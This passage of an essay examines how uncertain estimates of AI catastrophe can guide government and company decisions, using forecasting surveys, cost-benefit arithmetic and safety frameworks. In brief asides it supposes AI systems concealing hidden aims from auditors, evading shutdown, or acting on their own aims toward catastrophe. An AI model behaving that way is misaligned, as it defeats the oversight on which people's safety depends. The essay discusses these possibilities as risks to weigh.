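AI's progress is a better test, since neither side controls it. In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expected level among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

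The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between them roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of events brought the groups closer on this question, which four months of argument had not done on extinction. But 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

The median expert on the panel also gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a slightly earlier year, 2047. The institute reports no earlier forecasts of these dates, so they don't show a change. Before the survey closed, new evidence already suggested that some short-run forecasts might be too low. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4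 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The repeated question was about AI's impact, which could be good or bad, and the institute reports no matching before-and-after figures for catastrophe. LEAP's conditional estimates suggest roughly how much a change in expected progress should affect an estimate of catastrophe. Someone who accepts its experts' figures for 2050 (1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid) and moves ten percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid should raise their overall estimate by only 0.4 points. A larger change would require a new view of how dangerous rapid progress is.

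## How a decision can use a probability that may be wrong

Nobody can yet show which estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is right, but governments and companies have to make decisions about AI in the meantime. An error in the estimate doesn't always change which decision is best, because some measures are worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and others aren't worth taking at either figure.

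### Estimates as conjectures

One way to use an uncertain p(doom) is to treat it as Popper treated a scientific theory, as a conjecture for others to criticize. The forecaster states the event and the deadline, gives reasons, and says in advance what would change the estimate.

A forecaster might estimate a 5% chance that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2050. She thinks that companies will build AI more capable than people by 2035, that nobody will have a reliable way to check what it is trying to do, and that governments usually regulate only after accidents. She would lower her estimate to 2% if auditors learned to detect hidden aims in systems trained to conceal them, and raise it to 12% if an AI evaded shutdown outside a test. A critic can then dispute the 2035 date, or challenge her claim about regulation by pointing out that many governments banned human cloning before anyone had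 cloned a human.

Some estimates of the risk from engineered diseases already come close to this. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Models may already have some of these abilities, according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*.

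Active Site then ran a randomised trial of how much access to language models helps people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement, the risk of an outbreak would be double. After seeing the actual results, most of them slightly lowered their estimates, and the range of estimates narrowed. They also saw one another's forecasts, so some may have been responding to the group rather than the evidence. Even so, they had experimental results to discuss, which people estimating the risk of losing control of AI mostly lack.

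A critical rationalist could accept most of this procedure. Masrani objected to numbers offered instead of arguments, and this procedure includes the arguments. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he allows expected-value calculations as one kind of criticism among others. He thinks they are valid when the options, outcomes and values are clear and the choice can be repeated many times, as in a video game. But he could still ask what the forecaster's 5% adds, since a critic can attack all her reasons without it.

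The number adds a claim about how strong the reasons are. Someone else could accept all three reasons and still estimate 0.05%, because they think even an uncontrolled AI would be very unlikely to kill so many people. The two forecasters would then support very different budgets. Readers can also use the number to check whether the estimate is near the point at which a decision changes.

### When a measure is worth its cost

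Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, C the cost of a measure, and d the amount by which the measure reduces the probability of the catastrophe. The expected-value rule is to adopt the measure if

d × L > C.

The break-even reduction is therefore C/L. Suppose a government values the loss at $20 trillion and could set up an auditing programme for $40 billion. The programme is worth its cost if it reduces the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points.

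Two advisers might see the programme like this:

| | Risk without the programme | Share of the risk removed | Reduction (d) | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried adviser | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points | $20 billion |
| Calmer adviser | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points | $100 billion |

The worried adviser should oppose the programme and the calmer one should support it, although the worried adviser's p(doom) is ten times higher. A p(doom) sets only an upper limit on d, because a measure can't remove more risk than there is. An adviser who puts the risk below 0.2% should therefore reject the programme however well it works. But someone who puts the risk at 99% and thinks nothing will help should also spend nothing on prevention.

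A restriction can also raise the risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it would lower the risk by 0.5 points, and a 40% chance that it would raise the risk by 0.6 points by driving development to a less careful country. The expected reduction is then 0.06 points, worth only $12 billion.

A low p(doom) may also depend on the measures it seems to make unnecessary. If an engineer calls a dam safe because she expects the owner to keep inspecting it, her judgment is not a reason to cancel the inspections. Similarly, someone may put the risk from AI at 2% because they expect governments to act. To find d, the government therefore has to ask for two estimates, one with the measure and one without it.

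In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the rule to a package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

In such a catastrophe, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value saving a life by how much money people give up to avoid small risks, such as the extra wages they could earn in dangerous jobs. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the reduction is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is enough for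 the package to pass a cost-benefit test.

The package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to calculate a total risk of about 1.85% over the decade, so the package would have to remove only a thirtieth of the risk. If the total were ten times lower, it would have to remove a third. If the total were below 0.06%, no package at that price could break even.

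The weak point of the argument is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley assert without deriving. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours in 2025, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, so readers can conclude little about AI from the total.

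Applying the same values to the AI spending alone gives a break-even reduction of about 1 in 65,000. If the risk of an AI catastrophe this decade were 1%, the $10 billion would have to remove about 1/650 of that risk. If the risk were 0.01%, it would have to remove about 15%, which is not absurd. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 could therefore both support the spending. They would still need a reason to think that the research would reduce the risk rather than, for example, help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

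Much larger budgets are more sensitive to how effective the spending is. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a one-time risk of extinction ten years away. In the main case, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. With the risk held at 1%, the best level of spending depends on what share of the removable risk a full year's GDP would eliminate. If the share is half, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If it is a fifth, the best figure is 7.2%, and if it is only a tenth, the country should spend nothing.

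Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs. Each run gives the best choice for someone who knows how well spending works. A government doesn't know which run's values are correct, so the average isn't a recommendation. The ranges for effectiveness are assumptions, since nobody has measured how quickly money reduces this risk.

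### Why LEAP's two scenarios don't measure a policy

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, seems to give a value for d. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe under slow progress and under rapid progress. Under slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median experts' estimates were as follows.

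| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The gap for 2100 is eight percentage points. The experts didn't estimate the effect of any law, so the gap doesn't show that a law slowing AI down would reduce the risk by eight points. People who arrive at a hospital by ambulance die more often than people who arrive by taxi, but sending heart attack patients by taxi wouldn't save them. Similarly, progress might be slow because AI has reached technical limits that also make it less dangerous, and a law that delayed companies wouldn't create those limits.

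A law could change the risk within each scenario as well as the chance of each. Suppose progress is equally likely to be slow or rapid, and the risk by 2100 is 2% if it is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The total risk is then 6%. A law that raised the chance of slow progress to 60% would lower the total to 5.2%. But if the law also drove development to less careful companies, and so raised the risk under rapid progress to 13%, the total would be 6.4%, higher than without the law.

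The speed of progress may explain some of the gap. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before 10% of people had died, so their estimates already include guesses about future policy.

The study of engineered epidemics came closer to measuring d, because it asked experts about particular safeguards that a government could put in place. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and protections built into AI models, the experts' estimates fell back close to the original 0.3%. This fall is the experts' judgement, not a measured effect. If the safeguards reduced the yearly risk by one percentage point, they would save about 1,000 lives a year in expectation, worth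 $7 billion at the lowest US figure.

### What a government owes the people it restricts

A government may have no right to impose a measure even if the measure passes the expected-value test. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a ban on the open release of AI models burdens particular companies and users. They can ask for a justification, but if the government answers that forecasters put the risk at 10%, they have no way to examine that estimate.

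Officials may not understand the numbers either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that description for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as numbers, and policymakers take only a vague sense of fear from them.

This is a strong argument against a law based only on a number, but a weaker one against a law based on a published conjecture, because the public can examine the forecaster's reasons even if they can't verify her 5%. Requiring reasons that nobody could reasonably reject would also rule out much ordinary policy. Governments restrict reactors and travel even though reasonable people disagree about how likely a reactor is to melt down or a new virus is to spread.

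Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to AI with policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the existential risk is negligible. Preparing for pandemics is a good example. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, reducing the yearly risk of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. This calculation doesn't require a forecast of an unprecedented event.

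Smaller AI disasters could justify other measures of this kind. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could still support better security for power grids to guard against these smaller disasters.

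But a government that adopted only policies with benefits even when the risk is negligible would also be making a bet. Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and would help only if a particular theory of AI danger is true. In that case, it would reduce the risk of a $50 trillion loss by one percentage point, which is worth $500 billion. The measure is therefore worth its cost to anyone whose credence in the theory is above 20%, but this government would reject it even at 90%.

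A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly said that policies should be helpful on balance if the risk is high, not only if it is low.

Their rule that whoever proposes a restriction must justify it is a good reason to be wary of bans. But people who build a dangerous technology impose risks on others. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so exposing someone to a 1% risk of death is a harm of about $100,000. If the risk from AI were anywhere near 1%, a government that permitted it would owe an explanation to the people who bear the risk, just as it would owe one to the companies if it restricted AI.

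### How much an estimate could change

Two estimates of 5% may call for different decisions if one is likely to change soon and the other isn't. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, distinguish three things people may mean by confidence in an estimate: that the evidence behind it is reliable, that reasonable people's opinions lie within a narrow range, and that new information is unlikely to change it much. These can vary independently, and none of them is the same as the probability.

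Suppose the risk of a $4 trillion catastrophe is 5%, and a government could eliminate the risk for $300 billion. The expected benefit is $200 billion, so the government shouldn't pay. But suppose a study would reveal whether the risk is 20% or zero, with a one in four chance that it is 20%. At 20%, paying would bring a net benefit of $500 billion. A one in four chance of that makes the study worth up to $125 billion, if no catastrophe happens while the government waits. If no study could change the 5% estimate, none would be worth paying for.

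Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of existential risk from AI do badly on two of these tests, because the evidence is poor and opinions vary widely. They also suspect that hardly any evidence could change anyone's estimate. If that is right, governments have less reason to delay a decision until the estimates improve, because the estimates may not improve.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows how a range can confuse the person who has to decide. In spring 2011, US analysts and officials put the probability that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30% or 40% to 95%. President Obama said he found the discussion confusing and even misleading. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a decision-maker can always condense such a range into a single number, and that doing so is clearer. They think confidence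 is most useful for showing whether an estimate might shift if analysts gathered more information.

This is good advice for a president who must choose between a raid and no raid that night, but someone still has to choose the weights that turn the range into one number. Obama could ask each analyst how they had interpreted the same surveillance, whereas much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is over which weights to use. Lohn suggests that policymakers who hear a p(doom) also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers wouldn't produce a decision, but they would help a minister tell a 25% based on evidence from a 25% that mostly expresses ignorance.

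### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The expected-value rule is problematic when L is enormous. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God even if God's existence is improbable, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the claim that preventing extinction should always be society's top priority because extinction would also eliminate all possible future lives.

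Suppose a thousand trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save a million lives in expectation. A government that ranked policies by expected lives saved would have to prefer that reduction to a vaccine certain to save 900,000 people. But nobody can tell a reduction of one in a billion from a reduction of one in a trillion, or from an increase of one in a billion. A speculative argument that the vaccine might also help humanity survive could therefore reverse the ranking.

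Shulman and Thornley think this kind of argument would justify too much sacrifice, such as building sealed underground colonies and cutting pensions and medical care for very small reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept. They avoid this problem in their own calculation by leaving out people who don't exist yet. L is then large but limited, and the measures they recommend still pass a cost-benefit test.

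Ignoring very small probabilities is a less satisfactory solution. A government that ignored any risk reduction smaller than 1 in 100,000 would reject 1,000 measures that each reduced the risk by 1 in 200,000, even though together they might reduce it by half a percentage point. People also take small risks seriously in everyday life. Wearing a seat belt on a single journey reduces the chance of dying only slightly, but it is still worth the two seconds it takes.

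The comparison with Pascal also doesn't fit most published p(doom) figures, because they aren't tiny. Hubinger's is 10%, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that 1% would justify drastic policies if people believed it. They object to the 1% because no sound method produced it. The tiny number is more likely to be d, the amount by which an action reduces the risk. Someone can believe that the risk is 10% and that a particular grant would reduce it by one in a billion, and then the case for the grant depends on a number that nobody can estimate.

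### What governments and companies do with numbers

Aviation regulators limit the probability of a failure that would destroy an airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers can use the failure rates of parts to estimate whether a design meets that limit. AI companies have no comparable failure rates, and their safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do.

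OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The company then adds security controls and protections against misuse before releasing the model, without having to estimate how likely an attack is. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes developers' approach as precautionary because they have added safeguards to their most capable models while evidence about the real-world risk is still incomplete.

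Laws tend to define the harm in numbers but describe its probability only in words. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to estimate both the probability and the severity of serious harms, but allows them to express these estimates in words. Official documents also define loss of control differently, so two companies' estimates could differ because they refer to different events.

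Company risk reports can be just as vague. In a 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic considered whether the model might act on its own aims in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and called the risk very low but not completely negligible. One reader could take that to mean 1 in 100, and another 1 in a million. Hubinger's 10% covered all AI over ten years, including systems that nobody has built, so the two estimates don't conflict. But the report's wording makes it hard to tell how much of his 10% Anthropic would assign to the models it already sells.

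Governments can restrict a model without publishing a p(doom). In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

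People can test a model against a capability threshold before release, but they can't test a p(doom). Someone still has to decide which capability is dangerous enough to require safeguards and how much to spend on them, and the epidemic forecasts show how a probability could help. If AI reaching the virologists' level, along with the other abilities in the study, raises the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%, the increase of 1.2 percentage points means 1,200 more expected deaths a year. A regulator could compare that figure with the cost of the safeguards, and critics could dispute it.
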